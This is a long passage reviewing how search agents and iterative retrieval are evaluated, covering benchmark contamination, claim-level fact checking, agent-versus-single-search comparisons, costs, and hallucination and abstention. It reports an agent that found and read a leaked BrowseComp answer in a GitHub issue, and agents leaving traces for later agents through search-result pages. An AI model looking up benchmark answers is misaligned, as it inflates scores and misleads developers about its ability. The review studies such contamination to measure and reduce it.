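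*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared three programs for running the same agent on the same search index. With GPT-5.4, their accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was 84.7%, 91.5% and 94.9%. The best program, also called CORE, re-sorts the retrieved passages, shows the agent only the most relevant part of each, and leaves out text the agent has already received. Its score is higher than the 93.5% that GPT-4.1 reached when given all the evidence, so scores on BrowseComp-Plus are also close to their ceiling.

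The small collection probably makes these scores higher than they would be in a realistic search. Vuong and colleagues also tested CORE and GPT-5.4 on two related sets with far more documents:

| Test | Questions | Documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 100,195 | 94.9% |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 232 | 6 million | 51.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus on ClimbMix, a large web collection | 57 | 553 million | 68.4% |

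Accuracy was lower with 6 million documents than with 553 million, perhaps because the larger collection often repeats the same fact. The number of documents can't explain the whole drop, because the questions also differ. With only 57 questions, a single answer changes accuracy by almost two percentage points.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size by adding millions of web pages, making the collection nearly 100 times larger. They concluded that the rankings of retrievers and agents held up. But they ran the test only with Qwen3-32B and Search-R1, which answered at most about 10% of the questions correctly, so the result is weak evidence about agents that now score above 90%.

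### What the model knew before it searched

A fixed collection doesn't stop a model from answering from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* gave models BrowseComp questions without a search tool and counted a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. By this measure, called pass@4, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 20.4%. With search, their scores rose to 73.0% and 69.8%, about three points apart, but DeepSeek relied much more on search.

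Pass@4 makes a model's memory look stronger than it would in ordinary use. A model with a 14% chance of answering each question correctly on one attempt would get about 45% of questions right at least once in four independent attempts, since 1 − 0.86⁴ ≈ 0.45. Pass@4 scores therefore shouldn't be compared with single-attempt scores.

To reduce how much models can rely on memory, *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 new questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before its developers built the set. Without search, every model scored below 2%. The next table shows accuracy with search, averaged over four attempts.

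| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |

All 11 models scored lower on LiveBrowseComp's new questions than on BrowseComp, by 13.8 to 35.8 points. DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score but beat five other models on LiveBrowseComp. The new questions don't seem to be harder for people, who solved 31% of them, about the same as on BrowseComp. Much of the drop may therefore be because the models could answer more BrowseComp questions from memory. But recent, obscure facts may also appear on fewer pages, and agents may depend on repetition across pages more than people do.

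New questions also lose their advantage over time. *LiveBrowseComp* appeared in May 2026, and the training data of models trained since then may include some of the answers. A developer who reuses the set should first test the model without search.

### Answers that leak onto the web

An agent can also find the benchmark's answers while it searches. *Glasseek* (2026) describes an agent that came across a public GitHub issue correcting the spelling of a BrowseComp answer. The agent treated the issue as a likely match for its own question, opened the page and read the answer. The grader still marked its response wrong, so finding a leak doesn't always raise the score.

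Agents can leave clues for later agents. Some commercial websites turn each search query into a permanent page, so one agent's guesses can appear in another agent's search results, as described in *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*.

Leaked answers have had a small measured effect on BrowseComp scores. After publishing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its leak detection and found three more affected answers in the best single-agent run. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic also found 11 affected answers in the multi-agent run. When it repeated those questions with the leaks blocked, the agents still got eight right.

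Leaks are more common on older tests that many websites have copied. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six medical test sets and distinguished three kinds of leak: an agent's search results may include a site that hosts the benchmark, a page with the question but no answer, or a page with both.

Only finding a leaked answer consistently helped. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Tongyi DeepResearch's working answer was right in 7.7% of cases just before it found a leaked answer and in 89.7% just after. Answers often got worse when a benchmark site merely appeared in the search results, so counting suspicious web addresses can greatly overstate the problem.

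Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. Even frequent leaks may have little effect if the model already knows the material. For example, Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

A developer can block known benchmark sites, but copies of the benchmarks turn up elsewhere. Searching a fixed collection of documents is safer if its builders have removed pages containing leaked benchmark material, and using private questions is safer still. Keeping a full record of each search also lets someone check suspicious answers later.

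### Scoring each claim

Short-answer tests don't work for a long report, which can contain dozens of true and false statements. Claim-level scoring splits the text into atomic claims, each stating one fact, and checks them separately. If an agent writes that Dagny Hollman, curator of the Norwick Trials, founded Cobalt Laboratories in Harrowgate in 1953, but the documents give the year as 1951, claim-level scoring marks the year as wrong and checks her role and the location separately.

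| Atomic claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Hollman was the curator of the Norwick Trials | Supported |
| Hollman founded Cobalt Laboratories | Supported |
| Cobalt Laboratories began in Harrowgate | Supported |
| Cobalt Laboratories began in 1953 | Contradicted |

The sentence scores 75%, and the table shows exactly what is wrong with it. A widely used method of this kind is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, from 2024. Fan and colleagues describe how it works:

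1. A language model splits the response into claims that make sense on their own.
2. For each claim, the model writes a Google query and receives short snippets of the results. It does this five times, using the earlier results to write each new query.
3. The model decides whether the snippets support the claim.

SAFE can misjudge claims because it relies on search snippets. The snippet for Cobalt Laboratories' founding record might show the town and year but cut off the line naming Hollman, so SAFE could reject a true claim about her. Another snippet might mention the company's 1953 annual report, which SAFE could wrongly treat as evidence for the wrong founding year. Technical claims are especially vulnerable because the evidence is often in a table or deep inside a PDF.

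Fan and colleagues built a judge that opens the full pages and PDFs and keeps searching until it rates the evidence as sufficient, up to five searches. For each claim, it gives one verdict on whether the cited source exists and matches the citation, and another on whether the source supports the content. Two people labeled more than 120 claims from ten responses, then agreed on a final set of labels. The first row below shows how often the two people agreed with each other, and the other rows show how often each judge agreed with the final labels.

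| Judge | Source is real | Source supports the content |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| Fan and colleagues' judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |

The full-text judge beats SAFE on content by only about seven claims, so the size of its lead is uncertain. A judge like this is also a search agent, so it can write poor queries or stop searching too early.

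Even a fairly good judge can distort a low error rate. Suppose 10% of a system's claims are unsupported, and the judge mislabels 12% of supported and unsupported claims alike. The measured rate is then

0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.12 = 19.6%

For a system with a true rate of 5%, the measured rate is 15.8%. The first system makes unsupported claims twice as often, but its measured rate is only about 24% higher. Developers should therefore have people check a sample of both kinds of verdict before relying on small differences.

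A benchmark can test whether claims are true by checking them against the open web, since checking the cited pages shows only whether those pages support the claims. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* also checks claims that the agent makes during its search, which can expose an early mistake that isn't visible in the final report.

A system can raise its share of supported claims by writing less. If the agent writes only that Hollman was the curator of the Norwick Trials, it scores 100% without saying what she founded. A claim-level score needs to be paired with a measure of whether the answer includes the facts the user asked for. FACTS, for example, uses a list of essential facts for its image questions.

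## Comparing accuracy and cost with single-shot retrieval

Search agents usually beat single-shot retrieval in published comparisons, but extra searches are often not their only advantage. The agent may also read three times as much text, or use a language model to pick the best results while the baseline uses the retriever's top results. A fair comparison uses the same answering model, documents and retriever for both methods. It also gives the single-shot baseline a comparable amount of text and a reranker, a model that re-sorts a long list of results and keeps the best few.

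The choice of measure also affects the comparison. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports recall@1, which considers only the top-ranked document, on BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning. A single search scored 8.41%, while agents scored 43.49% with GPT-5-mini and 49.59% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent that has read several candidates can put the best one first, so a higher score can reflect better sorting as well as repeated searching, as in Wu and colleagues' MuSiQue test.

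### Iterative retrieval against perfect evidence

Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, compared iterative retrieval with giving a model all the correct passages at once, which is better than any real search. Eleven models answered 1,186 chemistry questions that each need one to four linked facts (hops). Each model answered every question with no documents, with the correct passages, and with iterative retrieval. The correct passages were those the dataset's builders had used to write the question, with nothing irrelevant added. They totalled only about 750 tokens even for a four-hop question.

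In the iterative condition, the first search used the question as the query and returned ten passages. The model then wrote a partial answer and either finished or wrote another query, up to five searches in total. At each step it received the ten newest passages and at most two from each earlier search.

For three of the models, the researchers added a fourth condition, in which the model got the correct passages and an instruction to reason step by step.

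| Model | No documents | Correct passages | Correct passages, told to reason | Iterative retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.5% | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 39.8% | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 73.9% | Not tested | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 71.7% | Not tested | 80.9% |
| Mistral Large | 32.3% | 72.6% | Not tested | 75.3% |
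| Average of all eleven | 37.2% | 69.1% | Not tested | 80.9% |

Every model scored higher with iterative retrieval than when it was given the correct passages, by 25.6 points for GPT-4o. The fourth condition, in which models were told to reason about the correct passages, explains most of the difference. Without that instruction, GPT-4o wrote ten tokens on average when given the correct passages, little more than the answer itself. During iterative retrieval it wrote 449, because it had to produce partial answers and queries. Adding the instruction recovered 21.8 of the 25.6 points for GPT-4o and about four-fifths of the gap for both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

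Longer output can't explain all of the remaining three or four points, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode wrote more when reasoning about the correct passages (910 tokens) than when searching (715). Astaraki and colleagues argue that receiving evidence in stages helps because the model can concentrate on one link at a time, update its working answer and fit the next query to it. The searches may also have found passages that state the same facts more clearly than the correct passages do.

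The researchers also point to a change of direction after the first search. In GPT-4o's case, 47.2% of second queries did not mention the key chemical named in its first partial answer, and the rate fell in later steps. They interpret this as the model correcting a weak first guess, but they had introduced the same measure as a sign that a model was losing track of its findings. The rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

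The study doesn't include an ordinary single search, so it can't show how much a developer would gain by replacing one with an agent. *Knowledge-Aware Iterative Retrieval for Multi-Agent Systems* (Song, 2025), an older and smaller study, compared agents with a single keyword search on 200 questions from each of six datasets. The agents beat the single search on all six, and on HotpotQA they also beat the passages that the dataset marks as correct.

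### How the chemistry searches failed

Astaraki and colleagues also examined why iterative retrieval failed, using only the questions each model had got wrong without documents. The table compares average accuracy with and without each problem.

| Problem | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| The search never found evidence for at least one needed fact, often the last | 49.2% | 77.9% |
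| The search fixed on a similar but wrong chemical family | 30.9% | 84.8% |
| The model stopped too early | 61.5% | 74.2% when it stopped at the right time |
| The model kept searching after it had enough | 73.2% | 74.2% when it stopped at the right time |

Fixating on the wrong chemical was the most damaging failure. When a question required phenoxyl compounds, the model might retrieve benzylic ones and then keep searching for more of them. This happened on 11.1% of questions with GPT-5 and 24.2% with Mistral Large. Stopping late had little effect on accuracy and mainly wasted tokens. These are correlations, and a hard question can cause both a bad search and a wrong answer. Each model's figures also cover a different set of questions, because the models could answer different questions from memory.

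For 87.3% of wrong answers, the retrieved text contained the right name or claim. Astaraki and colleagues call this composition failure and conclude that the models were worse at combining facts than at finding them. But the percentage overstates such failures because it includes cases where the name appeared without the evidence connecting it to the question. For example, an agent could retrieve the founding record of Cobalt Laboratories by luck and still have no reason to link it to the curator of the Norwick Trials.

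With iterative retrieval, the models also missed some questions that they got right in the other conditions. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions only by searching iteratively, but its overall accuracy was only 2.7 points higher than when it was given the correct passages, because it failed on many other questions that it had solved with those passages. On average, the models failed on 6.7% of the questions they could answer from memory when they searched.

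### Against a tuned single search

The agent's advantage can disappear when the baseline is a well-built search rather than a basic one. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a fixed pipeline that rewrites the question using HyDE, searches once and reranks the top 20 results. The agent had no reranker, but it could choose its own queries and search again.

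Parts of each system were tested separately. Two rows below use nDCG@10, which scores the top ten results from 0 to 100 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. The FiQA rows use questions about personal finance and give the share of answers that a judge model accepted.

| Test | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the query, four datasets (nDCG@10) | 52.8 | 55.6 |
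| Improving the list of results, two datasets (nDCG@10) | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| FiQA answers with Qwen3-0.6B | 51.4% | 58.4% |
| FiQA answers with Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| FiQA answers with Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.8% |

The agent rewrote queries better, but most of its advantage came from a 7.8-point lead on one set of general questions. The fixed pipeline was better at choosing among the results, and it gave better final answers on FiQA with every model except the smallest.

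The agent searched again in only 10% of cases, and it already had about half of the documents those searches retrieved. It had little reason to continue, since each question had only one to three relevant documents on average. The study is therefore good evidence for using a reranker, but weak evidence about questions that need several searches. Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest adding a reranker to the agent.

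*Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison between a fixed pipeline and an agent. Both used Claude Sonnet 5, the same 46,709 historical documents, and the same hybrid search and reranker. The fixed pipeline wrote several versions of the question at once, pooled the results and gave the model the top 15 passages. The agent got five passages per search, with no limit on the number of searches.

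On 120 open-ended questions, a judge model gave the agent an average of 4.21 out of 5 and the fixed pipeline 4.12, a difference small enough to be chance. The same answering model scored 2.31 without any documents, so adding the fixed pipeline raised the score about 20 times as much as switching from it to the agent.

The averages are similar, but results on individual questions differ widely. The agent did better on 41, the fixed pipeline on 44, and they tied on 35. On the 18 questions where the agent found the needed document only after its first search, it led by an average of 0.54 points. It also did better when it changed its queries more. Word overlap between consecutive queries was 7.6% on the questions where it won and 14.1% where it lost, which fits Ning and colleagues' finding that reworded queries return mostly the same documents.

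One of the agent's wins was a question about an imperial edict relayed on the ninth day of the fifth month. The relevant document had been split into two passages, and only one contained the date and the edict. The fixed pipeline kept one passage per document, happened to keep the wrong one, and reported that no such record existed. The agent found the same wrong passage in its third search, put the date back into its query, and found the right one in its fourth. Letting the pipeline keep both passages could also fix this case without an agent.

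The fixed pipeline, by contrast, did better on a question about how much customs revenue Fujian actually received. The correct answer, after two deductions, was 340,000 taels of silver. The agent's second query drifted by dropping one of the question's conditions. It asked for the total amount allocated instead of the final amount transferred, which led the agent to a later, unrelated transfer. The agent added three transfers together and answered 1,100,000 taels. The fixed pipeline had the right document and another that confirmed it among its 15 passages, and it gave the correct figure.

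Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 compare the two answers, along with their cited passages, and pick the better one. This raised the average to 4.36, significantly above either method alone, but it requires running both systems on every question.

### A case where the agent won clearly

At CERN, the particle physics laboratory, operators of the CMS experiment's computing systems use an assistant called Archi. Lugato, Lavezzo and colleagues (2026), in *Archi*, tested it on real questions from these operators. Archi searches about 10,000 manuals, web pages and support tickets, so diagnosing one fault can require evidence from several sources.

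CMS experts rated the answers without knowing which system produced them. With Qwen3.6-27B, the agent scored 3.74 out of 5 and single-shot retrieval scored 2.45. This agent used only the stored documents, not the live monitoring data that the full system can query. The experts rated the agent on 63 questions and single-shot retrieval on 53 of them, but this difference seems unlikely to explain such a large gap in scores.

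The two systems still differed in more than the number of searches. The agent could also look for exact strings and filter documents by their properties, and Lugato and colleagues don't describe a reranker for the single search. On a larger set of 213 questions, a model judge found a smaller gap, scoring the agent 4.33 and single-shot retrieval 3.91. Single-shot retrieval with GPT-5.5 scored 4.25 on the same set, close to the smaller Qwen model working as an agent. For some users, a better model with one search may be a reasonable alternative to an agent.

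### How many searches to allow

In *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, McCleary and Ghawaly (2026) measured how accuracy changes with the number of searches allowed. They tested six models on three question sets, with five passages per search. The table gives the unweighted average over the six models.

| Searches allowed | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
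| 1 | 59.2% | 56.1% | 17.4% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 71.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 72.1% | 75.1% | 28.5% |
| No limit | 76.6% | 74.9% | 34.4% |

McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that the gains flatten after about three searches. That holds on HotpotQA, where most of the improvement came from the second search. On the other two datasets, average accuracy rose by another five or six points when they removed the limit on searches, so three is a sensible starting point but not a general maximum.

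More searches can partly make up for a smaller model. On HotpotQA, Qwen 3 14B scored 75.33% with unlimited searches and an instruction to plan ahead, while the stronger o4-mini scored 70.17% with one search and 86.05% with two. The instruction to plan also mattered, because Qwen scored 64.45% with unlimited searches and no such instruction, lower than its 69.38% with three searches.

The one-search row is not a proper single-shot baseline because the model still worked as an agent and wrote its own query. McCleary and Ghawaly say they did not test an ordinary single search. Three searches also return up to 15 passages rather than five, so some of the gain may come from extra text. On HotpotQA, changing the retriever from keyword search to hybrid search with a reranker also raised the agents' accuracy by an average of 9.3 points.

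### Time and money

Extra searches cost more than their number suggests. A language model has no memory between calls, so an agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at each step. Suppose each search adds 2,000 tokens of text. If the model rereads everything after each of n searches, it reads

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n(n + 1) tokens

The total is 2,000 tokens for one search, 12,000 for three and 110,000 for ten. Carrying over only the best passages, as Astaraki and colleagues did, slows this growth.

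Published costs vary widely because the agents do such different amounts of work:

- **A light agent.** In Ferrazzi's tests, the agent read 2.7 times as many tokens as the fixed pipeline on FiQA and 3.6 times as many on a set of grammar questions. It wrote 1.7 to 1.8 times as many and took about 1.5 times as long. The paper's headline figure of "up to 3.6 times" refers to the tokens read, so the total bill would usually rise by less.
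- **Up to five searches.** Running the chemistry test cost Astaraki and colleagues about $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $40 with DeepSeek R1, or roughly nine and three cents per question.
- **A thorough agent.** Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity: Performance and Costs of Agentic Retrieval for Complex Tasks*, report an average of 107 seconds per query at NVIDIA, compared with 0.67 seconds for a single search. Their agents read about 764,000 tokens per query.

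NVIDIA's agents produced ranked lists of documents rather than answers, so their results show only how much the extra time improved retrieval. ViDoRe v3 is a set of business documents.

| Search method | ViDoRe v3 (nDCG@10) | BRIGHT (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|
| One search, weaker embedding model | 55.8 | 19.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b agent, weaker embedding model | 62.4 | 33.9 |
| One search, stronger embedding model | 64.4 | 38.3 |
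| gpt-oss-120b agent, stronger embedding model | 66.4 | 41.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 agent, stronger embedding model | 69.2 | 50.8 |

With the stronger embedding model, the Opus agent beat a single search by an average of 8.7 points. But on both sets, a single search with the stronger embedding model beat the gpt-oss agent using the weaker one. A better retriever can help more than an agent, and it adds far less delay. The agent helped most on BRIGHT, where the question and the useful document may have little obvious overlap. For example, a math problem may need a theorem it never mentions.

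### Choosing between them

The choice depends mainly on whether the words of the question are enough to find the evidence. If they are, a developer should start with a single search and improve it with hybrid search, several versions of the question, a reranker and 10 to 15 passages. That kind of pipeline matched the agent on Taiwanese history, and a similar one beat it on most of the finance tests. In DeclineCraft, where each answer depends on one passage, letting models search again raised accuracy by less than a point.

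Iterative retrieval is better when the next query needs a name or fact that only an earlier result can supply. A single search can do badly on such questions, as Qiu and colleagues' MuSiQue results showed. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, McCleary and Ghawaly's agents were right about twice as often with no search limit as with one search. The 18 Taiwanese questions where the document appeared late also support iterative retrieval, although they were only 15% of the set.

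A developer can tell which case applies by checking a sample of wrong answers from the single search. If the needed passage was among the top 100 results but not the top ten, a reranker may fix the problem. If it was missing from the top 100 and shares few words or ideas with the question, another search is more likely to help. If the model had the passage and misread it, the chemistry study suggests letting the model reason before it answers.

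Most real collections of questions include some that need only a single search and some that need more. A system could run a single search on every question and use a gap judge to decide which ones to pass to the agent. Suppose a single search costs one cent per question and the agent costs five cents. Of 100 questions, 20 need the agent, and the judge sends it 15 of those and 15 others by mistake. The total is $1.00 + 30 × $0.05 = $2.50, plus the cost of the judge, compared with $5.00 for using the agent on everything. The system loses up to five right answers, and if it loses all five, it saves about 50 cents for each. The cheaper system would do better on tokens per correctness here.

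These numbers are invented, and a real judge may do worse, as FAIR-RAG's seems to have on TriviaQA. Mistakenly sending a question to the agent can also cause harm beyond the wasted money, as happened with the customs revenue question.

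## Checking whether hallucination falls

Giving a model a search tool can reduce hallucination even if repeated searching doesn't. Many studies compare the same model with and without search. Others compare commercial products that differ in their models, search engines and instructions as well as in how often they search. To measure the effect of extra rounds of searching, researchers have to compare several rounds with one, using the same model and documents.

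### Search compared with no search

HalluHard, a benchmark from Fan and colleagues, has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require citations for factual claims. In the first three subjects, a claim counts as hallucinated if its source doesn't exist, doesn't match the citation, or doesn't support the claim. In programming, the whole answer counts as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

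The table shows hallucination rates for two models with and without search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

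Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and lowered it by 15.6 points for GPT-5.2. But with search, Opus did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 slightly worse on law. Newer models have since replaced both.

A true claim with the wrong source counts as hallucinated, so a 60% rate doesn't mean that 60% of the claims were false. The test favors models that can search, because a model working from memory has to recall its sources as well as its facts.

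On the research questions, search reduced bad references by a larger proportion than unsupported content. The share of Opus's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues' judge makes some mistakes, so these figures are approximate, but the gap between the two kinds of error is too large for those mistakes to explain.

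Fan and colleagues suggest that Opus may have done better because it cited more encyclopedia pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. A model can then cite a real paper and guess at its details. Searching for another paper wouldn't solve this problem unless the agent could read it.

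HalluHard also found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again in later turns, depending on the model and subject. A search agent's history can preserve its errors in the same way, but HalluHard used each product's default search settings and didn't vary the number of searches, so it can't show whether searching more affects this.

### Several rounds compared with one

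DeclineCraft varies the number of search rounds. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. Each configuration answered 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about Minecraft under three conditions: from memory, after one search for five passages, and with up to two further rounds of searching.

The 300 unanswerable questions concern features newer than the searchable documents, and Thakur and colleagues checked each one by hand. They also tested the models without retrieval, to see whether any had learned the new facts in training. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, but its training data ends in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed, so its correct answers were probably guesses based on how the game usually works. The other models' scores were no stronger evidence that they had seen the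 pages.

The first three rows below show how the models responded to unanswerable questions, averaged over the 40 configurations.

| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted not knowing (correct abstention) | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denied that the thing exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Gave an answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Accuracy on the answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

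One search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations and lowered it significantly in none. The extra rounds of search then significantly lowered it in 30 configurations and raised it in none. In those rounds, correct abstention fell from 56.3% to 24.7% for OLMo 3 32B Think, but only from 35.0% to 33.3% for Qwen3 8B without reasoning.

The extra rounds didn't make up for this on the answerable questions. Subtracting accuracy from the share of questions attempted gives a rough rate of wrong or incomplete answers. That rate was about 66% without retrieval, fell to 29% after one search, and stayed there with further rounds. On this test, the extra rounds therefore produced more false statements overall unless nearly every question had an answer in the documents.

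However, iteration had little chance to help on these questions, because each answer depends on one passage, which the first search had usually found. On multi-hop questions, extra rounds can prevent many wrong answers, which might outweigh the harm on unanswerable questions. The system also followed a fixed prompt, so an agent trained to search might behave differently. Still, the result fits Xie and colleagues' finding that o4-mini abstained correctly less often when it could search more.

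### How much of the loss comes from extra text

Thakur and colleagues also ran 11 of the models with a single search that returned ten passages, to estimate how much of the drop comes from the extra text rather than from the new queries or the self-check.

| Condition | Correct abstention, 11 models |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 12.2% |
| One search, five passages | 56.8% |
| One search, ten passages | 51.7% |
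| Up to three rounds | 44.9% |

Doubling the number of passages lowered correct abstention by 5.1 points, while iteration lowered it by 11.9. Extra text might therefore explain a little over 40% of the loss from iteration. This estimate is rough because the iterative system can stop after the first five passages or add up to five more per round, to a maximum of 15. A better comparison would be a single search that returned as many passages for each question as the iterative system used.

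Extra text can also raise accuracy by more than it lowers correct abstention. In a separate test of eight models, going from one passage to ten raised average accuracy from 54.7% to 72.2% and lowered correct abstention from 58.5% to 49.9%. Going from five passages to ten accounted for only 1.8 points of the accuracy gain and 2.5 points of the drop in correct abstention. Over all 40 configurations, iteration raised accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered correct abstention by 10.0. The two tests used different sets of models, but retrieving a few more passages at once looks better than iterating for questions of this kind.

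The kind of passage retrieved may matter as well as the number. Across 12 models, with a single search for five passages, the correct abstention rate was 59.4% with keyword search, 54.7% with hybrid search, and 49.8% with hybrid search plus query rewriting and reranking. Adding those two steps to hybrid search raised accuracy from 70.1% to 71.4%. One explanation is that passages closer to the question make it look more answerable, even when they lack the needed fact. Correct abstention fell in all 12 models when the two steps were added, but only 3 of 60 individual comparisons across all the alternative pipelines were statistically significant.

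The questions themselves also lead the search to related passages. Each begins with a short scenario. One, for example, describes riding a horse toward a fence, then asks about the horse's armor. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4% on average, and rose for all ten models they tested. People often include such background when they ask for help, so tests that use questions without it may overestimate how often a model will abstain.

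The self-check is another possible cause. The model is prompted to judge whether the context is sufficient and, if not, to write follow-up questions, but not to judge whether the available documents can answer the question at all. Once it has the results of its own follow-up questions, it may be more inclined to treat them as an answer. Testing this would require running the same searches without the self-check, which Thakur and colleagues didn't do.

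### Denying what the documents leave out

More than a third of the abstentions that disappeared with iteration became denials of the question's premise. For example, Qwen3 32B claimed that copper horse armor isn't a recognized item and offered the value for golden armor, 7, instead.

Some benchmarks would count this denial as a successful refusal, which can change how models compare. With one search, Command A responded that it did not know the answer to 69.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.1% for the Qwen3.5 models. Counting denials as well raises these rates to 72.0% and 73.9%. Even with denials counted as abstentions, the average rate still fell from 70.2% with one search to 63.9% with iteration, and the drop was significant in 22 configurations.

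Written reasoning can make denials more common. In 3,404 pairs of responses without retrieval, turning reasoning on changed 372 abstentions into denials and only 51 denials into abstentions. The models' instructions didn't include a warning that the game might contain items newer than their knowledge. Adding one might reduce denials, but Thakur and colleagues didn't test this.

A larger model isn't a reliable fix either. Among 20 open models, the larger ones were more accurate, but size was not significantly associated with correct abstention. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, among 17 leading models, skill at tasks was largely independent of correctly declining to act.

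### Where deep research agents go wrong

Deep research agents search many times for each report, but their developers rarely offer a version that searches only once. Comparisons of these products can therefore show which errors happen during a long search, but not whether more searching causes them.

DeepHalluBench, the test set introduced in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examines an agent's visible steps as well as its report. It sorts errors into four types:

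- **Grounding:** the agent makes a claim that its evidence doesn't support, or cites a document that doesn't support the claim.
- **Noise:** the agent retrieves relevant evidence but doesn't use it.
- **Intent:** the agent ignores one of the user's conditions or takes steps that depart from the request.
- **Propagation:** the agent plans a step using something it hallucinated earlier.

Only grounding errors are clearly hallucinations in the usual sense. Unused evidence and ignored conditions are omissions, though they can lead to false conclusions.

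The 100 tasks are deliberately difficult. The researchers ran questions from three existing test sets through two open-source agents and kept the 75 that produced the highest hallucination scores. They made the other 25 by changing a detail in a solvable question so that it had no answer. The rates below therefore don't show how often the agents fail in ordinary use. The score for unused evidence runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst.

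| Agent | Fabricated claims | Wrongly cited claims | Unused evidence | Ignored conditions | Steps built on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | Not visible | Not visible |
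| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

No agent did best on every measure. OpenAI's agent followed the user's conditions most closely but had the second-highest rate of fabricated claims. Salesforce's open-source agent left the least evidence unused, perhaps because it retrieved less, but it had the most citation errors.

In the five agents whose plans were visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps were based on an earlier hallucination. This rate doesn't include false claims that an agent simply repeats in its report. The researchers also traced links between errors more broadly and found that, for the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the search. Early errors have more time to affect later work, so some of this pattern would appear even if agents were equally likely to make errors throughout the search.

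A more direct problem for iterative retrieval is that the agents used far fewer passages from the later stages of a search, even when those passages were more relevant to the question. A third or fourth round can therefore find a fact that corrects an early conclusion, yet the report may stay the same. In Xiao and Yu's experiments on result order, agents similarly favored the results they saw first.

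Agents also seemed to favor evidence that appeared in many passages. The researchers grouped similar passages and compared large and small groups among the most relevant quarter. Agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. Part of this gap may come from the measure, which counts a group as used if the agent used any passage in it, so larger groups have more chances to qualify.

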